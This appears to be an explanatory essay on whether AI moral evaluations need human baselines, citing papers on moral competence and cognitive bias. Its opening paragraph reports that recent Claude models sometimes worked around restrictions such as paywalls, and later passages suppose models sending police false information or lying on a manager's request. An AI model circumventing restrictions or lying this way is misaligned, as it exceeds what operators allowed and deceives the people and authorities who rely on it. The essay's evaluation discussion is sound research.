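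The October report covers recent models, including Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, but it doesn't include a group of people doing the same jobs, so it can't show whether the models worked around restrictions more often than people would. Employees do sometimes ignore a paywall or a rule that gets in the way of their work, so the comparison would be interesting, but it would have little bearing on whether Anthropic should stop the models from doing this.

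### Judging models without a human baseline

Some philosophers think comparing models with people is the wrong way to assess the models. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 (75%) scored the models' answers against some reference standard, often the judgements of paid online workers, and 66 (96%) used a fixed set of cases. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so there is usually no correct answer for a model to match. Averaging people's opinions doesn't solve this, because different ways of combining them give different results, some of them self-contradictory.

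They propose asking whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it avoids clearly unacceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Researchers can test some of this without human data. For example, a model that tells the nurse not to report her colleague and also not to keep quiet has contradicted itself, regardless of how people would have answered.

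*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. Likewise, a model that behaved exactly like the volunteers in Pain versus Gain would let a stranger receive painful shocks to keep about £12.50. The two Qwen models that kept none of the money were unlike people, but most moral theories would rate their answers more highly. We also don't need a human baseline to know that a model shouldn't send the police false information about a murder.

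Kilov and colleagues still used people in their own experiments, as a measure of skill rather than as the right answer. In the first, 590 people compared responses to published vignettes without being told to look for a particular verdict. They judged six models at least as good as non-experts at every part of moral reasoning tested, such as spotting what matters and giving reasons, even though the researchers had picked the best human response to each vignette. In the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases and buried the morally important facts among irrelevant ones. Several models were significantly worse than people at finding those facts. Without the human comparison, it would have been hard to tell whether the models had done badly or the cases were too difficult.

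Judging models against norms also requires someone to choose the norms. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that choosing which human biases to remove from a model is itself an ethical decision, since some of them serve people well. For example, a model with omission bias, which favours inaction, may give poor advice about whistleblowing, but the same caution could be valuable when a model is about to submit a form to a government agency.

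Whether a human baseline is necessary depends on the claim. Researchers who want to use models in place of people in experiments need one, but they mostly lack one for choices with real consequences. Developers who want to know whether a model is safe can often judge its conduct without comparing it with people's. People deciding whether to delegate work to a model need both kinds of evidence. For example, a firm that plans to let a model file its tax returns should want to know whether the model would lie if a manager asked it to, and how often the accountant it replaces would refuse the same request.
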